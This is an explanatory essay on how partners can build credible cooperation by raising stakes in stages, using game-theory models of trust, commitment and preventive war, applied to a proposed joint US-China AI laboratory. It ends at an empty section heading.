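# Starting small: raising the stakes step by step to build credible cooperation

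## The problem a phased build-up is meant to solve

A phased build-up is a joint undertaking that its partners enlarge in stages, beginning each stage only if the previous one went well. For example, a firm might place a trial order with an unknown supplier, then double the order once the goods arrive. The method suits partners who would gain from working together but doubt each other's promises and have no court to enforce them. Rival states are the hardest case, because they can lose their security as well as their money if a partner cheats.

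One proposed use of a phased build-up is a joint laboratory where the United States and China would develop their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both countries could gain a great deal if both governments kept their commitments, and either could lose a great deal if the other did not. Such cooperation is difficult even between governments that both want it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

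### A dilemma in four payoffs

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means breaking the agreement for one's own gain. *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) uses a version played with tokens. Each player has x tokens. She can pull them towards herself at face value or push them to her partner, in which case the experimenters triple them. If both push, each receives 3x. If both pull, each keeps x. If only one pulls, she ends up with 4x, her own x plus 3x from her partner, and her partner gets nothing.

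| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3x, B gets 3x | A gets 0, B gets 4x |
| **A defects** | A gets 4x, B gets 0 | A gets x, B gets x |

The stake, x, is what a partner loses if the cooperation breaks down or the other side betrays it. If x is 10, a partner who cooperates when the other does not ends with 0 instead of the 10 she could have kept.

If the partner pushes, a player gets 4x by pulling and 3x by pushing. If the partner pulls, the player gets x by pulling and nothing by pushing. Pulling is better by x in both cases, so two players who reason this way both pull and get x each, although they would have received 3x each if both had pushed. This can happen without either player being malicious or mistaken. Raising x does not help, since it multiplies the gain from cooperating, the temptation to pull and the loss from pushing alone by the same factor.

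Real players do somewhat better than this. Andreoni and colleagues explain the experiment by assuming that some people prefer to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do the same. Governments may well contain such people, but it would be rash to design an agreement between rivals on that assumption alone.

### Why a promise is not enough

The players' promises to cooperate don't solve this problem by themselves, because they don't change the payoffs in the table. A player who has promised to push still gains x by pulling, and her partner knows it.

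In *An Essay on Bargaining* (*American Economic Review*, 1956), the economist Thomas Schelling thought the power to make a binding promise both valuable and scarce. Law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, since nobody would lend to a company that creditors could not take to court. Where there is no court, even two people who badly want a deal may fail to make one. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear to keep silent, but nothing will hold the prisoner to his oath once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who can then blackmail him into silence.

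The shameful act works as a hostage, something a party forfeits if it breaks its word. Schelling notes that in an earlier age the parties exchanged actual people. Suppose that, with the payoffs above, each player deposits something worth h and loses it if she defects. If her partner cooperates, she gets 4x − h by defecting and 3x by cooperating. If her partner defects, she gets x − h by defecting and 0 by cooperating. When h is larger than x, she does better by cooperating whatever her partner does, so her promise to cooperate is credible.

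Such a deposit is harder to arrange between states than the arithmetic alone would imply. Somebody has to hold it, and a rival may find a pretext for keeping it. Somebody also has to establish that a defection took place. Schelling observed that the parties to a bargain often cannot see whether the other side has kept it, as when a man sells his vote in a secret ballot. They must then tie the bargain to something they can see, such as the result of the election. A government that joined a shared AI project while continuing a secret parallel project at home would be in the same position as the bribed voter.

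The future of the relationship can also serve as a hostage, one that nobody needs to hold. If the same two players expect to meet again and again, each can cooperate for as long as the other does and stop for good after a betrayal. The strength of this deterrent depends on a player's discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives to a payoff one period later. Cooperating forever at a constant stake x is worth 3x/(1 − δ), while betraying now and living with mutual defection afterwards is worth 4x + δx/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as betrayal when δ is at least 1/3. A traitor gains x once but forgoes 2x in every later period, so betrayal is worthwhile only for someone who cares very little about later periods.

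A reliable partner, then, gains more from lasting cooperation than from betrayal, even at full scale. An unreliable partner will betray at some point because it gains more that way. It may be impatient, or it may expect to gain more from betrayal than the table allows. If both sides knew that they were both reliable, they could begin at full scale immediately, since x drops out of the calculation. But a government cannot observe how much weight another government, or its successor, will give to the future, and any leader has reason to claim to be patient.

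Committing the full stake at once is dangerous because a party that has trusted the wrong partner finds out when it has most to lose, and may have no chance to respond. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer a quiet life to a gunfight. Repeated dealings cannot sustain cooperation between them, however much they care about the future, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate. Likewise, in any undertaking where betrayal would be decisive, the threat to stop cooperating afterwards protects nobody.

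### Dividing one large act of trust into many small ones

Schelling proposed dividing the act of trust into smaller ones. He did so at the end of his discussion of promises, and then repeated the passage almost word for word in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), of which Schelling (1980) is a later edition.

Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does so too. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and whoever would pay first can see this, so neither pays. If they instead divide the million into a series of small contributions, each can test the other's good faith cheaply and stop if the other does. In his words, "no one ever need risk more than one small contribution at a time." If the parties pay in a hundred instalments of $10,000, a betrayal costs the victim $10,000, and the traitor gives up the benefit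 of their remaining cooperation.

Schelling added that the division changes the first payment as well as the later ones. Both sides can see what established trust will be worth to them, which removes most of the risk of starting.

The instalments help parties that have only one matter to settle, because dividing it creates future dealings between them. Where a larger negotiation lies ahead, Schelling recommended a looser version, in which the parties first find minor items and settle them for practice. Each can then show that it understands the value of good faith and knows that the other does too. He thought a record of past bargains would also keep a party from looking overeager when it proposes a new one. During the Cold War, he warned that if East and West ever settled every issue except the ultimate one, they might find it impossible even to open talks on that.

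A phased build-up combines these ideas and lets the steps grow. On a scale from 0 (no joint undertaking) to 1 (the undertaking at full scale), the partners start low and move up. A well-designed schedule also does some screening, because its stages are arranged so that unreliable partners reveal themselves while little is at stake.

The Red Cross story leaves some problems unsolved. Nothing comes after the last instalment, so a calculating party has no reason to pay it. If the other party foresees this, it may withhold the instalment before, and so on back to the beginning. Small steps limit what each side can lose, but they do not by themselves give either side a reason to honour the final step. That reason has to come from dealings that continue after the build-up ends, or from partners like those Andreoni and colleagues describe, who would rather cooperate than cheat so long as they expect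 the same in return. Increasing the steps adds another problem, because a patient traitor may wait for a bigger prize. The discount factor therefore limits how fast the stakes can rise. Some exchanges are also hard to split into steps. A million dollars can be paid in instalments, but the weights of an AI system, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to divide, because whoever copies them has the model.

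### The temptation to strike early

The danger discussed so far is that a partner takes the benefits and leaves. Rival states also face the danger of a preventive attack, in which a state that sees a rival growing stronger attacks now, by force, sabotage or cyber means, to stop that growth. This danger grows with the time a project takes.

Fearon showed that preventive wars can happen without fear or miscalculation. In his model, two states divide something of value in every period, and one of them is about to become stronger. They may fight even though each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and both know that war is wasteful.

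In an invented example, A and B share an income of 100 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 today. The winner of a war takes the whole stream permanently, and the war costs each side 50. B would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on.

- If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 50, or 550.
- If B waits, a war next year would be worth 250 to it, so A, by then the stronger, need offer no more than 25 a year. Even if A hands over this year's entire income to keep the peace, B's total is 100 + 0.9 × 250, or 325.

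B attacks, even though both states would have preferred a bargain that gave B 60 a year forever. B would then have 600 instead of the 550 it gets from war, and A would have 400 instead of 350. But A is the rising state, and from next year it could get 75 a year by demanding it. Nothing A says now can prevent it from making that demand later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the promise in the prisoner's dilemma is broken for the same reason.

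In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be invaded later. Its distrust does not depend on doubts about the rival's character, since even a well-meaning A would have 75 a year on offer. Fearon's historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power and what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and a Russian promise to hold back there would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

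Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general account of how shifts in power can lead to war. To avoid a war, a side that is weak now but will be strong later has to offer its rival enough to prevent an attack. It can offer everything it has today, but for later years it can credibly offer only what it would still be willing to hand over once it is strong. War destroys part of what the two are dividing, so peace leaves them a surplus to bargain with. That surplus is enough to satisfy the declining side if power shifts slowly, but no credible offer is enough if the shift in a single period is larger than the surplus. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power undermine promises in this way in preventive wars, in attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in disputes over territory that itself confers military strength.

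Fearon also mentions a remedy. If sources of power can be transferred reliably between states, the rising state may be better off giving some of its own away to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory allowed its neighbours comparable gains, as an example of this.

Researchers disagree about whether AI could shift power abruptly enough to set all this in motion. The debate is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a broad range of tasks and with some autonomy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Fearon, who doubts that AGI would allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect shield against its missiles. In his view, a country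 far ahead in AI therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a breakthrough could be enough to prompt a strike. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning.

Fearon's caution is a reason to lower our estimate of the danger, but his 1995 argument gives a reason to think some remains. The declining state in that argument fears worse terms, and a rival with a much larger economy and better conventional forces could impose them without threatening an invasion. Nuclear weapons make an open attack on such a rival extremely dangerous. They do much less to discourage sabotage or a cyber operation that the victim may be unable to trace, and Mueller counts such covert attacks among the hardest to deter.

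### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that in a race for a decisive military technology, the country that falls behind has a strong incentive to launch a preventive attack on the leader while it still can. They do not think disarmament would solve this problem, because a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gave up advanced AI would also lose the medicine, science and wealth they expect from it.

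They see more promise in sharing software, since it costs nothing to copy. The leader in an AI race could let the laggard catch up at any time by handing over its model, and if it always did so, nobody would gain a lasting advantage. But a mutual pledge to share fails because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

Goldstein and Salib propose a single laboratory, owned jointly by the United States and China, that would be the best in the world. It would merge leading American and Chinese companies (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek), recruit the strongest researchers from both countries, and receive both governments' AI investment. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two national versions, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two states would also split inference compute, the computing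 power used to run finished models rather than train them, roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib rightly insist on this, since a country with the same model but a ten-thousandth of its rival's chips would gain little from membership. With equal access to the leading system, neither state would fall behind, and so neither would have the motive to attack. They also expect safety to improve, because a laboratory that is not racing anyone can take the time to be careful.

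In Fearon's terms, the proposal offers a large compensation by sharing the source of power itself. At full scale the reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on the laboratory staying ahead of every other project. Goldstein and Salib's objection to a pledge to share also applies to their own scheme, since a member could run a secret parallel project. Such a project would presumably trail a laboratory that already had the best people and most of the money. But when the joint laboratory opened, it would still have to earn that lead, and each government would have to decide whether to send its best researchers and most valuable secrets to a partner it had good reason to doubt.

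Goldstein and Salib describe the laboratory as it would stand when finished. They don't say in what order the two countries might contribute to it, what test one should pass before the other contributes more, or how to begin from no cooperation at all. Founding the complete laboratory at once would stake everything on the first move. Building it in stages would limit what either country could lose to a betrayal, but it would also prolong the period in which the balance of power is shifting and the finished laboratory's protection is not yet in place.

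Anyone designing such a plan therefore has to work out whether the partners will stay in as the stakes grow, and whether anyone inside or outside the project will attack before it is complete.

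## Deciding whether to start small or commit at once

Partners can use early stages to find out who they are dealing with, to make sure that no single betrayal is worthwhile, to prove their own good faith, or to learn how to do the work together. Each purpose needs a different schedule, and a schedule that serves one purpose may undermine another.

### Screening out unreliable partners

*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) describes the conventional wisdom that a manager should give a new employee small assignments first, so that someone who is bound to shirk does so on work where the firm loses little.

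In the model, in each period one party sets the level of a joint project from 0 to 1, and the other then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the level. Betrayal ends the relationship, gives the traitor a one-time prize and inflicts a loss on the other party. The prize and the loss also grow with the level. Only the potential traitor knows how large his prize would be.

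Suppose one period of cooperation at full scale is worth 1 to each party and the discount factor is 0.9, so cooperating at full scale forever is worth 10. If both parties know that the prize for cheating at full scale is 8, they do best to start at full scale and stay there. If both know that it is 12, they cannot cooperate at any scale, because a smaller project reduces the prize and the value of the relationship in the same proportion. Starting small helps only when the party that sets the scale does not know whether her partner's prize is 8 or 12.

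She can then keep the level low for a while. A partner with a prize of 12 will betray her at some point, and she loses little if he does it early. Hua and Watson show that starting this way makes cooperation viable no matter how rare reliable partners are, as long as some exist. But the level has to grow gradually, or he will wait for the bigger prize.

Two of the model's conditions may not hold between rivals. In the model, the cautious party can reset the stakes every period, so she never commits anything permanently, and she sees a betrayal as soon as it happens. A government can stop paying into a joint fund, but it cannot take back techniques it has taught its partner's engineers, and it may not discover a secret parallel project for years.

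### Limiting what one betrayal can gain

Stages can also protect partners who have no doubts about each other, because each knows that the other is selfish.

With the token payoffs from the first section, suppose that each player has 100 tokens, each of which can be exchanged only once. If they exchange all 100 together, each player gains 100 by pulling, whatever the other does, and has nothing further to lose. Suppose instead that they exchange 50, then 25, then 12.5, halving the stake each time without end, and that each stops pushing for good if the other ever pulls. As before, a player who pulls at a stake of x gains x at once and forfeits twice every later stake. Because the later stakes add up to x, she forfeits 2x in total.

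| Step | Stake | Gain from defecting now | Loss on all later stakes | Exchanged so far if both push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 93.75 |

A player who defects loses twice what they gain at every step, including the first, where half the total is at stake. The players therefore do not have to like or trust each other. They learn nothing about each other from a smooth exchange, since a thoroughly selfish player has as much reason to cooperate as an honest one, so this kind of schedule can't be used for screening.

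As the level of the undertaking rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and on towards 1, the players' total exposure grows, but the steps shrink and the amount either player can lose in a single step falls.

This arithmetic assumes that a defector can keep only the current stake. A member of a joint laboratory who copied its model weights would also take the product of every earlier stage. If a player who defected at the second step gained all 75 tokens exchanged so far, rather than just that step's 25, she would gain more than the 50 she forfeited, and the plan would fail there. Shrinking steps are therefore safe only for contributions that a later defector cannot take.

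### Why the partners must not know which step is the last

Halving the stakes does not remove the last-step problem that the Red Cross instalments had. Suppose the players decide to finish in four steps of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5. Both will defect at the fourth, so a player who defects at the third gains 12.5 and loses only an exchange that would have failed anyway. The first two steps then fail for the same reason, and so would every step in a sequence of a thousand.

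In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) show how an uncertain ending can make gradual investment work. A seller spends money on something that benefits a buyer, but no court can verify the work, and the buyer can enjoy it without paying. If the seller does all the work first, the buyer pays nothing. The seller foresees this and does no work, which economists call the hold-up problem. Pitchford and Snyder let the seller do a little work, wait for the buyer to repay its cost, and then do a little more. After each instalment, there is a fixed chance that the relationship ends for reasons outside either party's control. It will almost certainly end at some point, but neither side ever knows that the present instalment is the last.

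The buyer pays because the seller would otherwise stop. As the work nears completion, the buyer has less left to lose, so the instalments have to shrink. In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1 and the chance of a breakdown after each instalment is 10 per cent. The instalments are about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, which add up to 0.49 after five rounds, and the total would approach 0.81 if the relationship never broke down. Because the early work is worth the most, the parties secure 70 per cent of the ideal gain even if the relationship ends after the first instalment, and 90 per cent on average. As the chance of a breakdown falls towards zero, the best outcome the parties can sustain approaches the ideal.

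Pitchford and Snyder compare this with the staged contracts that American public bodies use for work such as passenger rail in Atlanta and housing renovation in Baltimore. Under these contracts, a party may stop after any stage.

They also identify the most important assumption, that the buyer can inspect and repay each instalment at no cost. A known, fixed cost per step brings back the last-step problem. Suppose that verifying each step of the token exchange costs each player 1 token. The eighth stake is about 0.39, and exchanging it would benefit each player by only 0.78, so neither would do it. Both players then know that the seventh step is the last, so neither has a reason to cooperate there or, by the same logic, at any earlier step. Rival states would have to pay for inspectors, secure sites and negotiations at every stage, so their costs would be substantial.

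Pitchford and Snyder suggest that a finite series may still hold if the seller is willing to do the last bit of work, such as hammering in the final nail, for free. They note that people in laboratory games with a known end often cooperate for a number of rounds. Rival governments would be safer, though, relying on dealings that continue after the build-up.

Steps do not always have to shrink to remove the gain from betrayal. Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with Neher's 1999 model of venture capital, in which an entrepreneur may try to renegotiate once the investor has put money in. Each stage gives the investor more collateral, so her position improves as the project grows and the instalments eventually increase. The seller in Pitchford and Snyder's model gains no such security, and his position if anything gets worse. A designer should therefore ask what the more exposed partner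 would still hold if the project stopped after each stage.

### When partners cannot take their contributions back

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two parties who can increase their cooperation in any period but never reduce it. One of their examples is disarmament, because a state may find it hard to rebuild complex weapons after destroying them.

Irreversible contributions help cooperation because neither party can take back what it has given, but they also weaken punishment because the victim of a betrayal can only refuse to give more. A party that commits everything at the start has nothing left to withhold, so its partner loses nothing by failing to match it. Lockwood and Thomas prove that when contributions are irreversible, the parties cannot move to full cooperation immediately. If they cooperate at all, the level of cooperation must keep rising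 without ever reaching its limit. When both parties can withdraw their contributions, they can start at full cooperation if they are patient enough.

With the token payoffs, each unit contributed lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 3. The largest contributions the parties can sustain shrink each period to 1/(3δ) of their previous size.

- With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step can cover 63 per cent of the total, and each later step is 37 per cent of the one before.
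- With a discount factor of 2/3, the steps are exactly the halving series.
- With a discount factor of 0.5, the first step can cover only a third of the total.
- At 1/3 or below, the parties cannot cooperate at all.

Patient rivals can therefore start with a large step. Dividing the total into a hundred equal payments, as in Schelling's Red Cross story, further limits how much a cheated party can lose, but it delays the benefits.

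Lockwood and Thomas obtain a less favorable result when the benefits of cooperation level off smoothly instead of rising in a straight line. Near the ideal level, a further joint increase brings almost no benefit, but each party still gains noticeably by holding back its own share. The parties therefore never reach the ideal level, however patient they are, although more patient parties get closer to it. In one example with an ideal level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation begins at 0.4 and never passes 0.8.

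Committing in stages can make sense even when each step is easy to reverse. A government can raise a tariff again whenever it likes, yet countries have cut tariffs gradually through decades of trade talks. Lockwood and Thomas cite models in which a partial cut moves workers out of the protected industry, and some of them lose the skills that made them productive there. A return to protection is then worth less, which makes the next cut easier to sustain. If the early stages of a joint project similarly made a return to separate efforts less attractive, partners would be less tempted to abandon the project.

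The same reasoning covers partners who contribute to one shared project instead of swapping favours. In Admati and Perry's *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), two parties take turns contributing. If neither is willing to complete the project alone, they contribute nothing, even when both would gain from finishing it. In Marx and Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), everyone can contribute at the same time over many rounds but sees only the running total. They can still essentially complete the project if they are patient, have similar preferences and face a long horizon.

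Suppose every token paid into such a project brings each of two partners 0.75. The contributor then loses a net 0.25 per token and the other partner gains 0.75, the same one-to-three ratio as in the token exchange. Lockwood and Thomas show that their results carry over to this case, so with no deadline the partners again need a discount factor above 1/3.

Cooperation on a project can survive a known deadline if completing the project brings an extra benefit. A partner who can finish it by contributing the last 10 tokens gets 7.5 of them back. If the extra benefit is worth more than 2.5 tokens to her, she will contribute out of self-interest, and cooperation won't unravel. Without any extra benefit, it unravels as in the token exchange.

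The benefit has to reach the partner who makes the last contribution. In an example from Lockwood and Thomas, each party's payoff jumps only when the other completes its share, so neither ever completes its own, no matter how patient they are. Cooperation therefore has better prospects between two governments that both need the finished product of a joint laboratory than between two that each mainly want the other's secrets.

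### Proving good faith with a costly first move

None of this lets a reliable government quickly show that it is reliable. The political scientist Andrew Kydd made the best-known argument for a bold opening in his article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

Kydd distinguishes trustworthy states, which want to cooperate if the other side will, from untrustworthy ones, which would rather exploit the other side's cooperation. Two trustworthy states can end up in conflict because neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. To escape, one of them has to do something that an untrustworthy state would not dare to do. A gesture that carries little risk reveals nothing, because a state planning a betrayal can make it too. Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders made military concessions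 that he thought were risky enough to be convincing.

On this view, a sequence of tiny steps can be a waste of time. A traitor loses almost nothing by joining in cultural exchanges and joint statements, so ten of them are little better than one as evidence of good faith. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) describes the same problem in a prisoner's dilemma played twice. Low stakes in the first round make cooperation safer, but they also mean that a player gives up little by cooperating once in order to exploit the partner later, so the partner has reason to suspect an early cooperator. The model predicts that once the second round holds enough of the total stake, raising its share further makes defection in that round more likely among pairs who cooperated in the first.

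An example with tokens can show how costly a gesture must be. Suppose two states will exchange a stake of 100 tokens if they trust each other, and will otherwise both defect and keep 100 each. A reliable state that wins the other's trust receives 300, so trust is worth 200 to it. A traitor receives 400, so trust is worth 300 to it. Both kinds of state will make a gesture that costs any sender 20, but only the traitor will make one that costs any sender 250.

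With these payoffs, a gesture can tell the two kinds of state apart only if it lowers a traitor's payoff by more than 300 and a reliable state's by less than 200. A gesture that lowers both payoffs equally cannot do this, however large the loss. Opening every large computing site to foreign inspectors might come close. A state with a secret parallel project would lose the project, while a state without one would lose some privacy and perhaps some military secrets.

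One objection to committing at once is that a large gesture puts the state that makes it at risk. Suppose a reliable sender gives up 150 to make the gesture, then waits for a matching one before going further. If the other side is also reliable, the sender ends up 50 ahead. If the other side does nothing, the sender loses 150. The sender should therefore make the gesture only if it thinks the other side is at least 75 per cent likely to be reliable. A likelihood of 25 per cent would be enough if the sender had to give up only 50.

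This result is a problem for the bold approach, because the governments that most need reassurance are the ones that think this likelihood is low. Some large gestures are also dangerous. A state that handed over the weights of its best model would get its rival's attention, but it would also strengthen the rival permanently, because it could not take the weights back. Kydd's argument still holds in a narrower form. A first move has to be one that an unreliable state would lose a lot by making, and the best candidates are those that a reliable state can make at little loss.

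### Learning to work together

Well-meaning partners can still fail because they do not yet know how to do the work or how to tell bad luck from shirking. Sylvain Chassang's *Building Routines* (2010) models a relationship in which one party does not know when and how the other is able to help. At first she cannot tell whether he is shirking or had nothing useful to offer. To deter shirking, she has to punish disappointing results, including some that are nobody's fault, which wastes part of the value of cooperating. As they work together, she learns which actions lead to which results, so she can monitor him directly and the wasteful punishments can stop.

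The partners lose a lot while learning this way, so they may settle for the routines they already have and never discover better ones. Chassang uses this to explain why similar firms can differ in productivity for a long time. It also suggests that a joint laboratory's first-year habits, including bad ones, may last.

Starting small can also be a simpler way to learn, as an experiment that is worth running even if nobody is dishonest. Hua and Watson mention a 2003 model by Rauch and Watson in which both partners have the same information, neither knows whether the partnership will work, and starting small is sometimes best. They also cite Horstmann and Markusen, in whose model a multinational firm can hire a local sales agent to learn about a foreign market before deciding whether to invest there directly.

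Stages meant for learning should involve the same kind of work as the full project, on a smaller scale. Exchanging visiting scholars, for example, would teach two governments very little about running a shared computing cluster. Learning stages also need some tolerance for failure, which conflicts with screening. In Hua and Watson's game, a single betrayal ends the relationship for good. If two new partners applied that rule to every missed delivery, they would probably end a sound project over a customs delay. But excusing every missed delivery would let a partner disguise betrayal as a mistake. Two governments that need to learn and screen at the same time should agree beforehand which failures count as mistakes.

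### Which opening suits which conditions

The choice depends largely on what the partners don't know about each other and on whether they can take back what they commit.

| Conditions | Better opening |
|---|---|
| Each side doubts the other, can withdraw its stake and would notice a betrayal quickly | Small steps that grow |
| Both sides are selfish but patient, contributions are permanent, checks are cheap and nobody knows which step is the last | Steps that shrink, beginning with a fairly large one |
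| Both sides mean well but have never done this kind of work together | Small steps on realistic tasks, with room for honest mistakes |
| Both sides know that the other is reliable, and each can withdraw its stake | A large first move, up to full scale |
| Each side thinks the other is probably reliable, and some gesture would cost a traitor far more than a reliable state | A large first move of that particular kind |
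| One betrayal would be decisive at any scale, or would capture everything contributed so far | No joint project, unless the partners can keep the decisive asset out of it |
| The partners care little about the future, or each step costs more to check than it brings in | No joint project |

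## How fast the stakes can rise

Raising the stakes in steps can screen out unreliable partners only if they rise slowly enough that a cheater gains nothing by waiting for a bigger prize. Suppose two governments run a joint project at a tenth of its full scale for one year and intend to go to full scale in the second. A government that plans to cheat would do better to wait until the second year, so the other would learn nothing about its reliability from the trial. Hua and Watson's game shows how slowly the stakes have to rise.

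### The trust game

In Hua and Watson's model, the principal sets the level α and the agent can betray the principal. Each player gains αΔ from a period of cooperation of length Δ. If the agent betrays, the game ends, the agent gains αx and the principal loses αc.

A year of full-scale cooperation is worth 1 to each party, and x and c measure the prize and the loss in the same unit. If x is 20, the agent immediately gains as much from betrayal at full scale as from 20 years of full-scale cooperation, before discounting. Only the agent knows x, but the principal knows how likely each value is.

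An agent is reliable if his prize x is at most Δ/(1 − δ), the value of cooperating at full scale forever, so reliability depends on his patience as well as his temptation. With one-year periods, the cutoff is 10 for a discount factor δ of 0.9, as before, but only 5 for a δ of 0.8. An agent with a prize of 8 would be reliable in the first case but not in the second.

The unreliable agents with the largest prizes betray first, because the ordinary benefits of another year matter less next to a large prize.

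### Deriving the limit

Take an unreliable agent who faces a level of α in this period and expects α′ in the next. Betraying now brings him αx. If he cooperates now and betrays in the next period, he gets this period's benefit and a later prize, together worth αΔ + δα′x. He betrays now only if

αx ≥ αΔ + δα′x,

which rearranges to

α′/α ≤ (x − Δ)/(δx).

The pace limit caps the ratio of the next level to the present one at (1/δ)(1 − Δ/x), which is always below 1/δ. Growth by a factor of 1/δ per period would exactly compensate the agent for receiving his prize a period late. But he would also collect another period of benefits while he waited, so the level has to grow a little more slowly.

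If the level grows at the limit in every period, the agent gains nothing by waiting to betray, however long he waits. A single faster step can undo the screening done by many slow ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, x equal to 20 and a starting level of 10 per cent, an agent who betrays in the first year gets 2. If the partners kept to the limit for eleven years and then jumped to full scale in the twelfth, waiting for the jump would be worth about 7.1 to him at the outset, so the eleven slow years would screen out no agent with an x of 20.

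The table shows how long the level takes to climb from 10 per cent to full scale if it rises once a year at the fastest permitted rate.

| Discount factor | Agent's prize, x | Largest permitted ratio between one year's level and the last | Years from 10% to full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.019 | 126 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1.056 | 43 |
| 0.9 | However large | Below 1.111 | At least 22 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
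| 0.5 | However large | Below 2 | At least 4 |

The cases with prizes of 20 and 4 are comparable, since each prize is twice the largest that a reliable agent could have, but the agents differ in patience. An agent who values next year's prize at 90 per cent of this year's will wait for a modest increase, so the principal has to raise the stakes very slowly. An agent who values it at half will wait only if the stakes are about to rise by more than 50 per cent.

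These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured a government's discount factor or what it would gain by betraying a joint project. The starting level of 10 per cent is also arbitrary, and starting at 1 per cent would double the time each case takes to reach full scale. But the calculation suggests that two or three trial years at a low level are unlikely to expose a patient rival that expects full scale soon afterwards. Partners working to an AI timetable of a few years would need other ways to tell who is trustworthy.

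States behave in a somewhat similar way. They rarely make huge agreements on arms reductions or troop withdrawals quickly, according to a research award summary on Grantome, a grants database, that explains the idea of starting small. This is weak evidence for the theory, because slow legislatures and cautious generals would produce the same pattern.

### The hardest partner to screen out

The agent with a prize of 12 takes longer to screen than the greedier one (126 years versus 43) because he is only just unreliable. Lasting cooperation at full scale would be worth 10 to him, nearly as much as his prize, so even slight growth in the stakes is enough to keep him cooperating.

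Hua and Watson mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming a gap between the largest prize of any reliable agent and the smallest prize of any unreliable one. They also find that without the gap, every unreliable agent still betrays eventually, but at every date some have not yet done so, and the stakes never stop rising. A designer who insisted on removing all doubt before going to full scale would therefore never reach it.

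For partners near the dividing line between reliable and unreliable, changing the payoffs is more efficient than slowing growth. Suppose an agent whose prize for betrayal is 12 has to leave a deposit that grows with the level and is worth 3 at full scale. He forfeits the deposit if he betrays, so his net prize falls to 9 and he becomes reliable. Slow growth is better suited to strongly tempted partners, because no deposit they could afford would keep them from betraying.

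### What speeds the climb up, and what does not

More frequent reviews do not help much. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year and a prize of 20, raising the level every quarter instead of every year shortens the climb from 43 years to 42. A shorter period reduces the loss from waiting, but it reduces the reward for cooperating during that period in nearly the same proportion. As the periods shrink towards zero, the permitted growth rate approaches r − 1/x a year, where x is the prize and r is the discount rate (about 0.105 when the yearly discount factor is 0.9). Frequent inspections can still help if they catch a betrayal sooner and so reduce the prize, but the game leaves this out because the principal always sees a betrayal at once.

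Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who doubt each other and set the stakes together. The stakes rise faster, and the two kinds of partner separate sooner, than when the doubt is on one side only. A plausible reason is that a traitor who waits may be betrayed first. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that this happens and he loses his prize, the limit in the 43-year example rises from 1.056 to 1.173, and the climb takes 15 years. Rival governments nearly always doubt each other, so the one-sided figures probably overstate how long they need.

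The risk of an outside event that ends the project, such as a change of government, affects the traitor's calculation in the same way. It also makes the relationship itself less valuable. With a 10 per cent chance of collapse every year, lasting cooperation at full scale is worth about 5.3 instead of 10, so a partner with a prize of 8 is no longer reliable. Screening gradually reduces the risk that a partner is a traitor, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an election or a coup.

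Patience has the opposite effect when partners have nothing to hide. Lockwood and Thomas found that patient rivals whose contributions are permanent can begin with a bigger step. Angelucci and Orzach (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Searching for Collaboration*, where two players try out projects whose benefits may go mostly to one side and compensate each other with voluntary payments. Neither intends to exploit the other, and both can see everything that happens. A patient pair explores as many projects as it can from the start. An impatient pair whose members need an incentive to explore begins with a few and adds more only after finding some worth keeping, because those successes make the relationship more valuable and promises of payment believable.

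How fast partners should raise the stakes depends on whether they know each other's aims. If they do, patience is a reason to move quickly, but if one may be hiding its aims, patience lets it hide them for longer. Hidden aims are more likely between rival states, so a government that prides itself on thinking in decades should expect its patience to make its partner cautious.

### The pressure to skip ahead

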